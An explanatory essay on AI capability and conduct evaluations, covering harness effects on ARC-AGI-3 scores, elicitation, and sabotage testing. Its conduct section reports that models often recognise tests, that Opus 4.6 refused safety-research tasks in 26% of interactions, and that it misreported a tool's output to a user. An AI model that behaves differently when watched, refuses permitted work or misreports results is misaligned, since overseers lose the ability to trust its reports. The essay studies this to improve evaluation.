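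Even when a model obeys the rules, its score depends on the harness, the software that presents tasks to the model and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, and it scores models on how few actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that in September 2026 it got best scores of 62.7% and 99.9% from the same model.

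The "Standard" harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The "Provider Adapter" harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra on both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
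| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to max added 45 points on the Standard harness and less than one point on the other, where scores were so close to 100% that they had little room to rise. A tester who saw only the Standard results would conclude that Astra needs a lot of reasoning to play these games, while one who saw only the other results would conclude that reasoning hardly matters.

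OpenAI complained about the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark's harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

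OpenAI trains and sells its models with this kind of memory, so it treats the memory as an auxiliary condition that the test should supply. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should manage with its own notes, so it counts deciding what to remember as part of the capability. Each position suits a different claim. The 99.9% score is good evidence that Astra can work out unfamiliar games of this kind under some conditions. The 62.7% score measures how well it does when it must also choose what to write down.

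ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies' models because it gives them all the same interface. That interface can still place unequal demands on them, since deleting private reasoning may hurt a model more if it was trained to rely on that reasoning. Comparing scores from different harnesses is worse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including through TNW's own coverage, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

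### Elicitation before a denial

Elicitation is everything testers do to get a model's best performance, including prompts, tools, repeated attempts and extra training. Elicitation matters most when testers want to claim that a model cannot do something dangerous, since a better-equipped user might succeed where they failed.

Refusals can prevent testers from measuring what a released model can do, as with the hazardous chemistry questions. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic therefore reports testing a "helpful-only" version, which has not learned to refuse harmful requests. This version remained well below the ability needed to run an influence operation on its own, which is evidence that the capability is absent. The fully trained model refused, but that is evidence only of a safeguard, which somebody might get around. OpenAI likewise gave METR both a "railfree" version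 of Sol and the final one.

A helpful-only version differs slightly from the model that customers use. Its failure on a test is evidence of a limit in the released model only if the training that separates them added no relevant ability. Anthropic avoids some of this difficulty by releasing one model in two forms. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of the same model, with extra safeguards on Fable for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A test of Mythos is therefore also evidence about what the model behind Fable can do.

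Repeated attempts can reveal an ability that a single attempt would usually miss. If a model succeeds with probability *p* each time, and its attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Bean and colleagues cite a study by Phuong and colleagues in which the best scores came from answers the model was unlikely to produce, so it could complete the tasks but usually wouldn't. Counting the best of several attempts makes sense if a user can recognise a success, as with a program that either runs or crashes, but less sense if the first failure would get the user caught.

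Fine-tuning a model on similar tasks can teach it the required format or stop it from refusing to answer. If the model still fails, that is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability than failure with prompts alone. But if it succeeds after a lot of training, the training may have taught it the ability instead of revealing it.

A careful tester still leaves a margin between the best score and the level that would cause concern. OpenAI's two changes to the ARC-AGI-3 harness show how large that margin may need to be. Someone who saw Sol's 13.3% and concluded that it couldn't reach 25% would have been wrong, despite leaving a margin of nearly two to one. Anthropic's summary in the Opus 5 card describes the margin as "well below" and gives no number.

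A model can also exceed a test's threshold, which leaves no margin. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, describes such a case with Claude Opus 4.6. In one test of AI research ability, the model used an experimental set of tools to speed up a program 427-fold. The task's threshold was a 100-fold speedup, and Anthropic associated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic acknowledged that its tests could no longer cleanly rule out dangerous autonomy. According to the critique, the company's decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on general impressions.

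The advantage of such a survey is that people who use a model all day see it do many kinds of work under many conditions. But sixteen colleagues at the company that built the model are a small and hardly independent sample. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR later considered similar evidence from informal polls of Anthropic employees very weak, partly because people had answered with little effort. The employees had estimated that the company's newest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

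Developers also argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability by comparing it with other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports the company's own tests, but also notes that Sonnet 5 does not advance the capability frontier set by the company's stronger models. This comparison is reassuring only if the stronger models are also stronger at the dangerous task in question. The general factor in benchmark scores makes that likely, but models also have individual strengths and weaknesses that a ranking by general ability would miss.

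Finally, the meaning of a denial depends on the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic changed how it describes the threat posed by new biological and chemical weapons. The concern used to be a model that significantly helps people make them, and is now a model that can substitute for scarce, world-leading experts. Anthropic calls this a clarification in its card, while Mowshowitz calls it a weakening because a model has to be more capable to cross the line. The same test results could support a denial under the new wording but not under the old.

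### Tests of conduct

Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model because the model so often said it was being tested. The evaluator was Apollo Research, and the case appears in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo was examining conduct rather than capability, looking for signs that the model would act against the wishes of its developer or users.

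Apollo found no flagrant misconduct in preliminary tests of Opus 4.6, but the model's outputs frequently mentioned that it was being evaluated. Apollo decided that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment and stated that its tests should not count as evidence for or against the model's good conduct. This is stricter than publishing a score with a warning, because readers could quote a reassuring score without the warning.

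The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spent three working days testing whether an early version of Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research if an AI company used it internally. It found no instances of sabotage in its set of tasks.

Concluding from that result that "Opus 4.6 does not sabotage safety research" requires several more assumptions. One is that the model does not sabotage tasks on rare occasions that the tests missed. If the Institute had run 300 tests, a model that sabotages one task in a thousand would have a 74% chance of passing them all. Refusals weaken the evidence further, because a model that refuses a task has little chance to sabotage it. Opus 4.6 refused safety research tasks in 26% of interactions. At that rate, 78 of the 300 tests would end in refusal, and passing the other 222 would be compatible with a sabotage rate of up to about 1.3%.

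The reader would also have to assume that the model behaves the same way outside tests, and the Institute's own figures give reason for doubt:

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified which of two conversations was a test | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single test as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned tests least often, although it was the best at recognising them. The 2.3% rate also contrasts with the high rates Apollo observed, so how often a model mentions tests probably depends on the scenario. The Institute acknowledged these problems, and added that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios and no risks other than sabotage. It therefore restricted its conclusion to what happened in its own tests, and the evidence supports that conclusion.

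Anthropic's card also describes a case in which a capability caused what looked like dishonesty. A tool returned 492 for a mathematics problem whose answer was 491, but the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Anthropic's researchers traced the network's activity and found that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this answer outweighed the tool's. The false report therefore began with correct arithmetic rather than a plan to deceive, although features associated with deception became active after the model had written it. A model that was worse at arithmetic might have copied 492 and passed an honesty test.

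### What the documents support and what they assume

| Claim | Conclusion and its support | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Astra can work out unfamiliar games | Presence, from a score of 99.9% | The games were unfamiliar to it |
| Sol cannot fully automate AI research | Absence, from other benchmarks and the trend | Sol is not an exception to the trend |
| Opus 5 cannot run an influence operation alone | Absence, from a helpful-only version | The testers came close to its best performance |
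| Opus 4.6 did not sabotage research in the Institute's tests | None of the four, since it describes conduct | None, unless the reader extends it to ordinary use |

Published evaluations pay the least attention to specificity. ARC Prize designed its games to test exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning, but they produce one score. METR's time horizon also combines every skill that a software task requires. A combined score is often enough, because many users, like the shop with Spanish orders, only need to know whether a model can do the whole job. Specificity matters more when somebody uses the score to predict how the model will do on different work.

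METR has begun to test that prediction about transfer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents its updated capability evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. High scores on tasks that a computer can mark therefore don't guarantee good judgement on other tasks.

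The same gap affects METR's estimate, published earlier that month, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Infobae reports that the estimate covers well-defined tasks and has a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also reports METR's warning that an index of easily checked tasks could exaggerate the real improvement. Readers can't examine most of the evidence that METR found most useful, because Anthropic removed it from the published report as confidential.

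Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that benchmark time horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that models can complete. He relies on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, where work is messier than in a test. He attributes part of the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. His data include little from Anthropic, which he says has not published comparable detail.

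A score for one version of a model may not apply to the next. By early December, OpenAI's latest model was GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197* (2026), found more intelligent but less useful in many ways. This is only one user's impression, but it is a reason to retest new versions.
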